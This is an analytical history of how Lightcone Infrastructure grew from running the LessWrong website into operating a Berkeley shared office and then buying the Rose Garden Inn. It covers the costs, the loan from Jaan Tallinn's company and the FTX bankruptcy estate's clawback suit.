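# From the LessWrong team to Lighthaven: how Lightcone Infrastructure moved from a website to a Berkeley campus

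## Why the LessWrong team took on more than a website

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, a website for essays and discussion on reasoning and on risks from artificial intelligence, and Lighthaven, a venue for events and programmes in a former hotel. It grew out of a small team that Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation, put together in 2017 to rescue the website. Over the next six years the team expanded its work beyond the website, opened a shared office in rented rooms, bought the hotel and closed the office. It made the first of these decisions gradually, between about 2019 and 2021.

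### The website before 2019

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who works on the dangers of AI, started LessWrong in 2009. He had been posting on a group blog with the economist Robin Hanson and others, and *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) recounts how he started the new site with the Sequences, his long run of daily essays on overcoming errors such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. The people who gathered there to study and practise better reasoning are called the rationality community. Many also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, and a good number work on AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Habryka calls these overlapping groups and their funders the ecosystem.

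Activity on the site peaked in 2011–13, at more than 15,000 pageviews a day, and was lowest in 2016–17. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives several reasons why core members stopped posting around 2013. Some writers left for their own blogs, other projects needed people's time, and the in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area was growing. Meeting in person had therefore already drawn people away from the website years before anyone on the team proposed a campus. One hostile user made things worse by creating hundreds of fake accounts a day to vote down people he disliked, and the site's old copy of Reddit's code gave moderators no way to stop him.

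Habryka had just left a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the EA movement's central organisations, when he decided to revive LessWrong. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017) lists the first team as Habryka and Ben Pace, who worked full-time, and Matthew Graves, who helped part-time while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment group in Berkeley. They replaced the code, planned better moderation and opened the new site to the public in September 2017. Their first funding was an $80,000 grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from a single donor. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that teaches reasoning techniques, was the fiscal sponsor, so it received and accounted for the project's money. Habryka also promised core contributors that he would keep the site healthy for five years, because writers had told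 him they would not commit to a site they expected to decline.

Larger funders followed. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, the site and Lightcone had together received over $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Another $2 million came from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to EA, had given $760,000.

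The rescue partly worked. Usage figures the team published in 2019, in *Data Analysis of LW*, showed that the number of people writing posts each month had climbed back to about 75% of its historical level and that more newcomers were voting than ever before. Commenting had not recovered. New users arrived about as fast as others left, so most measures had barely changed since the relaunch. In the comments on the post, a team member conceded that LessWrong had not reached "the nonprofit analog of product-market fit", meaning that the team had no repeatable way to turn its work into large amounts of intellectual progress.

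This plateau seems relevant to the team's decision to widen its work, although Habryka's later explanations do not rely on it. A team has more reason to look elsewhere when its site is active but not growing than when it is doubling every year. The team also had wider aims before 2021. *A Brief History of LessWrong* already describes it as an organisation trying to build "community, culture, and technology", with the website as one part of that.

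### What users said they lacked

Every year the team interviewed many of the site's core contributors. By Habryka's account, sometime between 2019 and 2021 they stopped talking about the site and instead said they wanted better co-founders or a place to work through ideas in depth. Changes to the website wouldn't provide either. The team had defined its job as improving intellectual progress on a few problems, above all AI, so it concluded that its work should extend beyond the website to address these obstacles.

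This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because it doesn't show why a team of web developers should be the ones to provide the co-founders users need. The team could have kept improving the site and left in-person work to CFAR, which already ran workshops and reunions, or it could have pressed funders to start something new. Habryka gave a reason in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021), the post in which he announced the change. He wrote that many parts of the community deserved attention and that his team seemed "the best positioned organization" to see that they got it. He cited conversations with more than a thousand people over four years. However, he only summarized the interviews, without counting how many people raised each need, and the team had picked the interviewees because it valued their contributions.

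He also wrote in the announcement that ensuring the website went well "no longer seems sufficient" for improving the long-term future. A surprised reader asked whether he had ever thought it was. Habryka answered that he had never expected a great LessWrong to remove the risk of human extinction in most possible futures. But he had believed that his work on the site would make the difference in a good number of futures, and that the online part would be enough to secure many of them. He now thought those futures also depended on things the site could not provide.

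When pressed on what these were, he named a campus where people could talk face to face, and three broader abilities that he thought a community would need for advanced AI to go well. It would have to do very good research and act fast in crises, since he thought there would probably be roughly ten more years at least as turbulent as 2020 before human-level AI. Some of its members would also have to negotiate over high stakes and large resources, more coherently than people do now. A forum can plausibly help with the research, but I find it much harder to see how one prepares people for a crisis or a negotiation, where they need to know and trust each other beforehand. I take this to be the core of his case for a physical place.

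### An emptied Bay Area

The pandemic made the in-person gap obvious and loosened people's ties to where they lived. Few saw the point of paying $3,500 a month for a studio apartment when they could not go anywhere, and many left. In autumn 2020 the community argued at length about whether to come back. A MIRI staff member wrote in the discussion of *The Rationalist Community's Location Problem* (2020) that MIRI was "very seriously considering" a move elsewhere in the United States or to Canada.

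A MIRI employee who writes as mingyuan summed up the argument that November in *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020). She estimated that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic, and she reported Habryka's suspicion that the community basically would not exist without its Berkeley hub. She and her housemates went through everyone they knew and found five people who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. Graves, replying to her, doubted that the community depended so much on Berkeley. He thought New York, Boston and Seattle would still have had groups if MIRI had always been in Oxford, and that those groups would perhaps have been healthier because they would not have lost members to California. He thought concentration helped people get work done, but that being spread out helped with recruiting.

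MIRI even looked for a campus of its own. In the spring of 2021, *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* set out the requirements: at least 20 acres, quiet, near a city, with room to build. The two favourites were near Bellingham in Washington State and Peekskill in New York. By the end of June MIRI had decided to stay, mainly because it was too unsure of its strategy to justify moving. Habryka's team would have found it harder to win support for a Berkeley campus if one of the community's oldest organisations had moved away. With people about to choose again where to live, the team saw a chance to plan shared spaces in the Bay Area almost from scratch.

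### The Sanity and Survival Summit

The team's first large in-person project was the Sanity and Survival Summit, a five-day retreat in 2021 on a ranch in the wider Bay Area. Habryka borrowed the format from Amazon, where meetings often begin with everyone silently reading a memo. Anyone who wanted to run a session had to write a memo of at least two pages and post it beforehand. Each session opened with at least ten minutes of silent reading and note-taking, continued with questions for the writer, and usually ended in a group exercise or a negotiation. The organisers tried to keep each session to nine or ten people and ran many at once. Someone who missed a session could read the memo and find its writer.

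The ranch's layout made it easy to find people. Its five buildings stood around a large field, and guests tended to talk on the porches or on couches in the middle. The groups were far enough apart for privacy, but anyone could look across the field and see who was where. Habryka noticed that the distance also let people signal without speaking whether others could join a conversation. As he walked up, the speakers would either turn towards him or stay facing each other, and more often than not he took the hint and walked on. He later considered the ranch a substantial influence on Lighthaven's design.

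At the end, the organisers asked the guests whether to build a campus. Habryka recalls that 75 to 80% said they would very seriously consider changing their lives, including where they lived, if the infrastructure existed.

The number is striking but unreliable. The team had invited people it knew and trusted, who it thought embodied the values of LessWrong and had a decent chance of mattering to humanity's future. The organisers, who hoped to build the campus, asked the question at the end of an event that had gone well, and their guests had spent about a year and a half largely alone or in small households. Habryka says the organisers acknowledged at the time that this would bias the answers. Saying that one would consider a move is also not a commitment to move. Attendance is uncertain too. Habryka gave it as 60 to 70 in his announcement but later remembered about 80, so somewhere between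 45 and 64 people said they would consider moving.

The selection is less of a problem than it first looks. If a campus depends on a core of respected people whom others will follow, those were the right people to ask, and a cool response from them would probably have killed the idea. Their warm response justified a cheap trial, but it was weak evidence about whether hundreds of others would come.

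### The announcement of October 2021

When Habryka published the announcement on 1 October 2021, the team was already doing a good deal besides LessWrong. It had built software that helped Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distribute more than $30 million in grants. It had helped build and run two other forums, one for EA and one for AI alignment, and had supported dozens of online gatherings and hundreds of local meetups. The retreat had taken place, and the team had opened an office.

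The old name could no longer carry all this. "LessWrong" might mean the website, the organisation, or the group within the organisation that looked after the website. Habryka realised the name had to go when he heard himself tell a meeting that LessWrong needed to work out "what the LessWrong team should set as a top priority for LessWrong". The new name comes from physics, where a light cone is the region of space and time that a signal from a given point can reach, and he chose it for the scale of the future that humanity might shape. (The team then called its office the Lightcone Offices, and within months had much the same problem again.)

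The reorganisation created a campus team and a site team. Ruben Bloom took over the website. Habryka, who had rebuilt the site, still fixed the occasional bug but now spent most of his time on management, which was an early drawback of the decision. Lightcone and CFAR remained one legal entity with separate leadership, sharing only the person who handled taxes and expenses.

Most of the argument under the post was about pay. Lightcone offered 30% less than a candidate could earn in industry, so someone who could earn $450,000 would get $315,000. Salaries started at $150,000. Critics asked why an organisation with such important work would economise on staff when they believed the movement had plenty of money. One warned that the policy paid people less the more they shared the organisation's values, which gave them a reason to hide those values. Defenders answered that the salaries were far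 above what nonprofits normally pay and that the discount put off applicants who came only for the money. Habryka clarified that he meant roughly 30% off a person's best offer, within limits, since Lightcone could not have paid Bankman-Fried ten billion dollars if he had joined instead of founding FTX. Critics also said that the supply of people willing to take such a cut would run out, which is a serious worry if a whole movement adopts the policy but less of one for Lightcone, which was advertising three positions.

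The campus itself was discussed only briefly. A line inviting applications from anyone who might want to build a campus for 1,000 people gave no site, budget or date. By mingyuan's estimate, at least 400 rationalists lived in the entire Bay Area before the pandemic, so a campus of that size implied drawing in many people from elsewhere.

One commenter, whom another reader calls Jacob, objected to that. A friend of his wanted to leave finance for AI safety but hesitated because every organisation he might join would require a move to the Bay Area, away from his partner, his house and his city. Jacob thought this was inefficient as well as hard on people. He said Bay Area groups were all competing for the same few candidates and complaining of a shortage, while New York, Austin, Seattle and London were full of qualified people with nowhere to apply. He suggested that Lightcone start an office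 somewhere else. A strategy consultant went further and questioned whether teams needed to work side by side at all, having seen no link between office arrangements and team performance across dozens of organisations.

In its reply, the team conceded much of Jacob's point. It wrote that success in five to ten years would mean a hub of perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area and growing hubs of 50 to 200 in other cities. But an office needs organisations to fill it, and only the Bay Area had enough to give the team a foothold. That foothold was the office that had opened in downtown Berkeley that August. This is a good reason for starting in Berkeley, but it does not address the complaint that each new project there makes it harder to start in the next city, and the friend in finance would still have had to move.

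## Testing a shared office in rented rooms, 2021 to 2023

The team opened the Lightcone Offices to find out whether people would come, as most guests at the summit had suggested they might. In August 2021 it rented a floor in downtown Berkeley from WeWork, a company that lets furnished offices on short terms, and made it a free workspace for people in the ecosystem. Ben Pace, who had helped revive LessWrong in 2017, managed it.

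### The price of flexibility

The team chose WeWork mainly for speed. The office was running within three weeks, whereas an ordinary lease would have taken longer to sign and committed the team for 12 to 24 months. Habryka recalls renting for about three months at a time. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), he and Pace estimate that they paid about 1.5 times the rent they needed to. The rent was $70,000 a month, so they paid roughly $23,000 a month extra to avoid a long lease.

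The premium for flexibility was worth paying for the first few months, when nobody knew whether people wanted an office. It is harder to justify after that. The team kept paying it for about a year while deciding where to move permanently, often wanting to be able to leave within two months. In hindsight, a two-year lease at the lower rent would have been cheaper, even if the rooms had stood empty from March 2023 until the lease ended. It would have cost about $1.1 million, compared with nearly $1.4 million for 20 months of one floor at WeWork.

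But the team did use its freedom when SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, needed room for its scholars. Pace spent a couple of weeks adding and furnishing a second floor and hired another support person, all at no charge to the programme. He gave the floor up when demand fell.

### What it cost and how many came

Besides rent, the office cost about $35,000 a month for food and drink and $5,000 a month for contractors' time. Habryka and Pace guessed that Lightcone's own staff time cost another $75,000 a year. Rent and the other monthly costs add up to $1.32 million a year, and staff time brings the total to just under $1.4 million. One commenter misread the staff figure as monthly and calculated a total of $185,000 a month, or $2.22 million a year. Another commenter then based an argument on that total.

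The ordinary monthly figures exclude the five or six months when the team had two floors, rent was closer to $140,000 a month, and the food bill was higher. The team guessed that the office had cost about $3 million in total. Pace separately estimated the furniture at $136,000 and expected to reuse about half of it.

In June 2023 Habryka put the previous year's cost of "Lightcone Offices & Lighthouses" at $2.25 million. The Lighthouses were houses where people visiting the office, or in town for an event, could book a room for up to three weeks. The total was about $850,000 more than the office normally cost per year. If the second floor was rented during that year, its rent would explain $350,000 to $420,000 of the difference. The houses, along with extra food and furniture, probably account for much of the rest.

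The team estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office in all, and that somewhat more than 100 had more or less permanent access. Divided among 100 regular members, the office's cost of $1.4 million a year comes to less than $1,200 a month each, including meals, which is not extravagant for Berkeley. When the office was about to close, Pace told members they could rent their rooms directly from WeWork for $1,000 to $6,000 a month, depending on the number of desks.

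The team's best record of use was a weekly count of the different people who swiped in with a keycard in 2022. The count varied a good deal with the season. It left out guests, whom members often brought, and the team thought the true figures were 30 to 50% higher. It also left out the office's first months, in 2021. The total of 500 to 600 people therefore combines about 300 from the records with the team's guess that another 200 to 300 had also come.

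The trial was meant to test whether people wanted an office. Keycard records show that many did when it was free and served lunch, but not whether anyone would have paid for it or whether people got more done there than they would have at home. Someone who came in for a meal and a chat counts the same as someone who spent the week on a hard research problem, and a busy month may only mean that a programme had sent its scholars.

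### Who got in

Three organisations had their main office there: FAR, an AI safety research group; AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop; and Encultured, a start-up that wanted to use a video game to work on AI safety. Independent researchers also worked there, as did SERI MATS scholars, who came for two and a half months at a time. In a comment under *The LessWrong team is now Lightcone Infrastructure*, a team member hoped to also have consultants in the office who could review literature or build websites for whoever needed it.

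Pace lists three tests that decided much of who could come:

1. The Lightcone team respected the person's work on reducing existential risk, or was excited about it.
2. The person or their organisation was in good standing in the EA and longtermist world. Widely read research counted, as did major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and so did working with people who had these things.
3. The person would not repel or frighten many of the others, and had not, in the team's view, broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault.

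In the office's last year, Pace chose whom to admit mainly by their standing in the EA world. He tried to ask what a good custodian of the EA community would do with the space, which often differed from what he would have done himself. For instance, he would make an effort to welcome the first EA from a poorly connected country, even if the person's work did not excite him. This is a defensible way to run an office meant for a whole movement, since otherwise one manager's taste decides who belongs. But it also repeats any mistakes the movement's funders and leading figures have already made about people. Pace wrote, for example, that he expected Bankman-Fried would have got in if the office had existed five years earlier and Bankman-Fried had asked to join.

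Habryka regretted giving in to strong social pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people from the office, which he later called "probably a terrible mistake". He also worried that by founding the office he had entrenched a social hierarchy that had little to do with what he cared about.

Applying the tests took a lot of work. Pace writes at the start of *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023) that he would read some of an applicant's public writing and ask a couple of references he trusted, many of whom were surprisingly frank. This worked poorly when the complaints about an applicant were vague. Two people from Nonlinear, a small EA organisation, asked to come for a week in March 2023, and their own references were positive. Someone else advised strongly against them, passing on complaints from people who did not want to come forward. Pace thought that anyone could abuse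 a system that banned people over vague anonymous reports, so he let the two visit and told them of his concern. On their first day, another person in the office privately objected. Pace spent 100 to 200 hours investigating, and Nonlinear disputes much of what he then published.

In *Tell people as early as possible it’s not going to work out* (2025), a memo for Lightcone's staff, Habryka lists the office among the groups whose membership his team has had to control. He advises working to find out early whether someone fits, partly because people who are asked to leave after making a place their home can become its fiercest enemies. One reader doubted that anybody can pick out such people at the start. The Nonlinear visit gives that doubt some support, because Pace's checks beforehand had turned up only a few good references and a rumour.

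### Pace's case against offices

Besides the doubts he and Habryka had about the ecosystem, Pace had come to doubt that an office was the right tool, partly for practical reasons. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a space, and ideally half, to notice what was going wrong and how its culture was changing. Once Lightcone had a second site to look after, the travelling made it harder for the team to concentrate.

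He also found an office hard to experiment with. He might want to help people start projects or raise the standard of argument, but someone who provides desks has mostly promised to supply a basic resource and not interfere. Rearranging the working lives of a hundred people who have come to rely on an office is much harder than changing the format of next month's workshop if this month's fails.

Lightcone also made a large commitment to people it did not know well. It gave SERI MATS scholars two-and-a-half-month places before anyone on the team had spent much time thinking with them. Pace would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and then invest in a smaller number. He wrote that if he were designing a space from scratch, it would be something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats for different audiences, perhaps with a small office for independent alignment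 researchers.

His most serious complaint was that people did little for each other. He had hoped for a common spirit and looked for signs of it in the songs, stories and in-jokes that groups make about themselves, but soon after the opening he felt it would not develop. The exceptions included Alex Mennen's maths talks, John Wentworth's exercises in finding new ways to frame a problem, and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how learning systems come to have values. But few new projects came out of the office, except between people who already had a long history together.

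Pace thought the office mostly failed to supply better co-founders. This matters more than the other complaints, because the team had widened its work after LessWrong's contributors said they wanted such co-founders. He wasn't really sure why the office had failed, but he thought one reason was that an office leaves out other parts of life, such as socialising. That would be an argument for a campus.

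His account is an impression, and he had reason to distrust it. Before announcing the closure, he interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each. They told him of several good effects of the office he had not known about, and he came away more hopeful about building something similar in future. Since he learned of these effects only in the last few weeks, he had probably missed some collaborations too.

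### What the residents made of it

One person who had worked there during a summer with SERI MATS wrote that being able to talk to many alignment researchers had made them learn more than three times faster. This was their impression, and they were comparing the office with a place where nobody else worked on alignment, so it is better evidence of the drawbacks of isolation than of the benefits of this office. The programme's mentors presumably deserve some of the credit too. Pace was less enthusiastic about what the scholars produced, saying that many had tried to write good LessWrong posts but only a few had written great ones.

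Another commenter tried to work out whether the money could have done more elsewhere. He assumed that 30 people worked in the office full-time and would be a third less productive without it, so the office added ten person-months of work each month. He argued that $185,000 a month, the mistaken total, could instead cover salaries, lodging and desks for 50 new people in Europe. The real cost of about $116,000 would cover 31 people, still more than ten. But the result depends heavily on the guess of 30 workers. If 100 members had each gained as much, the office would have added 33 person-months, and the two options would be about even. Pace replied that it is easy to find 50 people who will take free money and much harder to get them to do something specific and difficult. He thought free offices were worth providing only where good teams were already at work.

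A researcher who had been in the office since shortly after it opened had more detailed advice for anyone starting another. He would choose people who want to understand agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, over people whose main aim is to reduce the risk from AI. He would also look for people who work hard at improving themselves or others, and he wanted each quality in at least 60 to 70% of members. Whatever the criteria, he thought the manager should have to refuse some competent and well-regarded applicants, because otherwise members would end up competing for status. He would admit very few people who mainly do strategy, forecasting or recruitment for the field. He thought conversations in the Lightcone Offices had drifted to those subjects far too often, since anyone can join in.

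One reader strongly disagreed, because selecting this way could lock in one approach to AI safety research. Another thought it suited a single small office but warned that without some strategists, the researchers might never notice that their work was useless. Limiting the advice to small offices seems right, because an office of 15 people can select narrowly if others nearby select differently. The Lightcone Offices were trying to serve a whole movement and would have had to give that up to follow the advice.

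His last suggestion was to charge for desks, even if grants covered most of the price. When desks are free there is always a queue, so the manager has to keep refusing people, and he believed this had worn the Lightcone team down. The team came to agree. In early 2025 one member wrote that they had learned from both the office and Lighthaven to charge whenever possible, even if that meant losing some worthwhile arrangements. FAR now runs its own shared office, where visitors can stay free for up to four weeks and longer-term members pay enough to cover the running costs.

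## Finding, financing and buying the Rose Garden Inn

Habryka had been sketching plans for a permanent campus since before the WeWork office opened, but Lightcone did not find a site it could buy until 2022.

### The search

He wrote an early plan the way Amazon plans a product, as a press release for something that didn't exist yet, with answers to likely questions. It described a campus in the Presidio, a former army base in San Francisco that is now a federal park, where tenants can take long leases but cannot buy. Habryka preferred Treasure Island, halfway across the bay between San Francisco and Berkeley, because some people he talked to wanted to be in the city and others in the East Bay, and he pictured them crossing by boat. But most of the people he wanted to work with were already in the East Bay, and he concluded that the campus had to be there.

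He then searched the East Bay on Google Maps, property by property, and picked out eight or nine that felt right. Most weren't for sale, but the team approached some owners anyway. Several of the most attractive were religious buildings. On 10 March 2022 Habryka and a colleague went to see what they thought was a shared office near the downtown station, but it was Dharma College, a Buddhist school with 35,000 square feet and plenty of spare room. The colleague asked to look behind some locked doors and found a temple with a 40-foot ceiling, full of golden statues. The director was open to renting them most of the building while she kept her daily meditation classes upstairs, but the team strongly preferred to own an entire property. They eventually narrowed the choice to the inn and a former religious school in the hills.

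The team also considered renting another office and nearly signed a lease in 2022. At the last minute, the landlord said the lift needed replacing and would be out of use for the first two months. The team had heavy furniture to move up about three floors and the landlord wouldn't negotiate, so the deal fell through.

Episodes like this strengthened the case for owning. Habryka's colleague later listed things an owner could do without asking anyone, such as nailing whiteboards along every wall or turning a four-person office into a four-person bedroom in a few days. He also complained that fire rules at the last office had prevented them from having a fully dark nap room, but this is a weaker argument for owning because owners have to obey fire rules too.

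### Renting the hotel before buying it

The Rose Garden Inn had five buildings around a courtyard, a layout somewhat like the one Habryka had liked at the ranch. He recalls approaching the owner and finding that he could persuade him to sell. The owner probably needed less persuading than this suggests, because he had already tried to sell. The property firm JLL had advertised the hotel in a brochure, *Rose Garden Inn*. It has a 2021 copyright and a time stamp of 17 March 2021 in its web address, about a year before the visit to Dharma College. JLL offered 40 rooms with permission to build 17 more, and no contract tying a buyer to a hotel brand or manager. The lack of such a contract suited a buyer who didn't want to run an ordinary hotel. The brochure gives no asking price, so it doesn't help in judging whether Lightcone got a good deal at $16.5 million.

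The hotel was in poor condition. Its Tripadvisor rating had fallen from 3.8 to 2.3 in four years, and Habryka describes reviews complaining of rats, a mattress spring that drew blood, and rain coming in through a fireplace. He knew it needed a lot of work, but the buildings were so oddly constructed that he had very little idea how much.

Lightcone offered to rent the entire hotel for two months while it negotiated with the owner. During that time, it would hold events there and start renovating some of the worst rooms. The owner worried that the team would knock holes in his walls and leave. Habryka gradually won him over by starting with smaller jobs and introducing him to Lightcone's general contractor.

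The rental let the team test the two things it was least sure of. It could run events to see whether the buildings and garden suited gatherings, and open up bad rooms to find hidden damage and learn what repairs cost before committing most of the money. If either test had gone badly, Lightcone could have walked away, losing what it had spent on rent and repairs and perhaps a deposit, instead of owning a hotel it couldn't afford to fix. Habryka doubts that Lightcone could have taken the risk without the rental.

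After the trial, Lightcone still faced a large renovation bill. The loan set aside $3.5 million for the work, but Habryka's fundraising appeal *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) puts the whole renovation at about $6 million. Lightcone had to cover the difference itself, though it may have planned to do so from the start.

### A loan from a donor

The $20 million loan came from Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Tallinn, who was already one of Lightcone's main donors. It covered the purchase price and the $3.5 million for building work. Interest is about 5%, or $1 million a year, and the lender has a claim on the property if Lightcone stops paying. A LessWrong user called adamrat found Slimrock's name in county property records and on a list of FTX's creditors, and asked about it in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* (2023). Habryka wrote that June that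 the money was Tallinn's.

The loan terms were generous, since banks rarely lend more than a building is worth and Habryka valued the property at about $19 million in June 2023, less than the loan. Lightcone had also bought a neighbouring house for about $1 million in cash. When it later tried to mortgage the house, banks were so puzzled by its use for conferences that Habryka feared having to pay 10 or 11% interest.

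Habryka guessed that Tallinn had been earning 10 to 20% a year on his other investments. If Tallinn could have kept earning that much, lending $20 million at 5% cost him $1 million to $3 million a year in lost returns. Habryka thought the loan might still be good for Tallinn because it moved some of his wealth out of cryptocurrency. But he said he wasn't confident of this, and that the lost returns could easily outweigh everything else in his calculations.

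### What Lightcone spent

In June 2023 Habryka published a breakdown of Lightcone's spending over "the last year". He didn't give exact dates, but the period included much of 2022.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Campus renovation | $6,250,000 |
| Lightcone Offices and Lighthouses | $2,250,000 |
| LessWrong | $1,200,000 |
| Administration, overhead and other projects | $800,000 |
| **Total** | **$10,500,000** |

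The renovation took about 60% of the money, more than five times as much as the website. That includes nine months' pay for two core staff and two contractors. Habryka estimated that the work had added $3.2 million to the property's value, which would bring the net total down to $7.3 million. He warned that the table was a misleading guide to future spending, because the renovation would be useful for years and FTX had heavily supported that year's spending. He forecast net spending of $3 million for the following year, after subtracting $1 million of income from renting out the space.

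One reader suspected that the inn had taken more money and staff time than it was worth, and asked whether Lightcone could have rented hotels when it needed them. In his reply, Habryka compared the inn mainly with office space.

### Renting or buying

His estimate was that owning the inn would cost about $1.15 million a year. The sum works roughly like this:

1. Interest on the loan is $1 million a year.
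2. Upkeep is $700,000.
3. Some $3.5 million of the construction work had not raised the property's value. Spread over the seven years he expected to use the venue, that is $500,000 a year.
4. If a $19 million property gains 5% a year, Lightcone gets back $950,000 in value.

This comes to $1.25 million, slightly above his figure, which was evidently approximate. More importantly, the fourth step almost exactly cancels the first. If the property does not appreciate, the cost rises to $2.2 million a year.

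Habryka compared the inn with two floors of the WeWork, which he said had cost about $1.2 million a year. A commenter whose organisation had recently looked for offices in Berkeley objected that WeWork charges a large premium for short lets. Ordinary landlords were asking $3.25 to $3.75 per square foot a month, or $780,000 to $900,000 a year for a space the size of the inn.

| Option | Indoor square feet | Cost per year | Cost per square foot |
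|---|---|---|---|
| Two WeWork floors | 14,000 | $1.2 million | $86 |
| Ordinary office lease | 20,000 | $780,000–900,000 | $39–45 |
| Inn, gaining 5% a year | 20,000 | $1.15 million | $58 |
| Inn, with no gain in value | 20,000 | $2.2 million | $110 |

On these figures, the inn has to appreciate about 2.6% a year to match the cost of the WeWork, and about 7% to match that of an ordinary lease. The WeWork figure may be too low, though. Habryka and Pace had elsewhere put the rent for two floors at close to $140,000 a month, or about $120 per square foot a year, which is more than the inn costs even with no appreciation.

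Habryka agreed that $800,000 to $900,000 was also a reasonable comparison, but pointed out that an ordinary lease doesn't include utilities and servicing. The inn also has about 20,000 square feet of usable outdoor space, and people can sleep there, both real advantages for a venue. A team that only needed desks would very likely have paid less for an ordinary lease, especially as Bay Area office rents had fallen so far since the pandemic that some landlords were accepting month-to-month tenants.

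The calculation also counts appreciation as income. Lightcone has to pay interest and upkeep in cash each year, whatever happens to the property market, and a rise in the value of its buildings doesn't provide that cash. Upkeep has also cost more than Habryka assumed. It came to $1.6 million in 2024, including staff and improvements, although the venue was busier than he had expected and brought in more money.

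### Signing as FTX failed

Habryka remembers signing the final purchase agreement on 8 November 2022, two days after what he calls the collapse of FTX. He describes a weekend when funding for the whole field was shrinking and he could still pull out. But lawyers for FTX's bankruptcy estate say Lightcone closed on the purchase "on or about" 4 November, the Friday before that weekend.

If the lawyers are right, it was too late to pull out of the purchase by the time FTX was failing. Habryka was speaking from memory about two years later, and the two dates may refer to different documents. Either way, Lightcone had committed to the project well before the crisis. Habryka wrote in 2023 that Lightcone had bought the inn and started the renovation before FTX collapsed, and the first payment towards the deposit dates from July 2022.

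One reason he gives for going ahead is that he considers the inn one of the "lowest trust" projects Lightcone has taken on, meaning that it depends less than most on other people's goodwill. LessWrong's benefits are spread thinly over a huge number of readers. Nobody wants advertisements on it, and he knew of no other good way to make money from it, so it relies on donations. A venue can turn away people who don't pay, which made the inn look safer than another donation-funded project when a major donor had just failed.

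This was a reason to prefer a venue to another website, but it didn't show that Lightcone could afford one. The purchase was possible that November, despite the collapse of FTX, because the money for the building itself came from elsewhere. Tallinn provided the loan, and the main grants for the project came from Open Philanthropy and others. Habryka had planned the inn around grants and expected it to lose about $1 million a year. He says it was only in 2024 that he began to believe it could break even.

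### The FTX estate's claim

FTX had nevertheless given Lightcone a lot of money for its other work. In June 2023, Habryka thought there were good arguments that Lightcone owed FTX's creditors about $1.5 million, and that the estate might ask for as much as $4 million. The estate filed a clawback suit on 13 May 2024. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some of the money that an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it failed, even from people who took it in good faith. The court docket, reproduced in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists CFAR, Lightcone and the company that bought the inn among the defendants in case 24-50066.

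The estate wanted almost $5 million. Two of its allegations concerned the inn directly:

- FTX's foundation arranged payments of $500,000 on 13 July and 18 August 2022 to a title company, which handles the money in a property sale, as a deposit on the inn. The estate said this was a loan and that FTX's records showed no repayment.
- The foundation gave Lightcone a $1.5 million grant for general support on 3 October 2022. The estate believed that a material part of it had gone towards buying and renovating the inn, but a plaintiff can make this kind of allegation before seeing the other side's accounts.

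The Guardian reported these allegations in 2024 and later corrected its article. A critic complained that even the corrected version mentioned Habryka's denial only in the tenth paragraph and the evidence he supplied only in the fiftieth. Another commenter, familiar with such lawsuits, thought the newspaper had reported the complaint's figures fairly. He added that the estate had a legal motive to tie FTX's money to a valuable building and that Lightcone had a motive to deny it.

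Habryka says Lightcone received about $4 million in grants, not $5 million, and had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and its sister forum for AI alignment. He says that Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of its remaining $900,000 or so, and that the estate refused without a counter-offer. He also says FTX never gave money directly for the inn.

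His account of the purchase price is plausible. Tallinn's loan covered the full $16.5 million, so Lightcone didn't need to keep FTX's deposit, and FTX's books were so poor that a missing repayment is weak evidence that none was made. The renovation is harder to separate from FTX's money. It cost about $2.5 million more than the loan provided for, and Habryka wrote that the project had cut into the funding Lightcone received in 2022. Some of that funding came from FTX and was free for general use. Even if Lightcone spent all of FTX's money on other things, those grants would have freed up other money for the building.

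Habryka reports in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that the two sides settled in 2024 for $1.7 million, close to his estimate from the year before. Legal fees came to about another 15% of what FTX had given. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, the parent body of the fund he finances, paid for the settlement. In exchange, Tallinn is halving the donations he would otherwise make to Lightcone on the fund's recommendation until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million.

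### The loan since the settlement

Lightcone could not raise money while the estate was suing it, and by late 2024 it had almost none left. Habryka lent Lightcone all his savings and gave up his salary. Tallinn postponed that November's interest payment to March 2025, which left Lightcone with two payments of $1 million in one year. It made both, with help from grants in the middle of 2025, and did not have to borrow against the house next door.

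Lightcone entered 2026 with no overdue interest but less than a month's money in the bank. Habryka had warned in December 2025 that if Lightcone raised less than $1.4 million, he would expect to close it and start selling the campus. By June 2026, Lightcone's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 given towards a $2 million goal, though it may not count gifts made by other routes.

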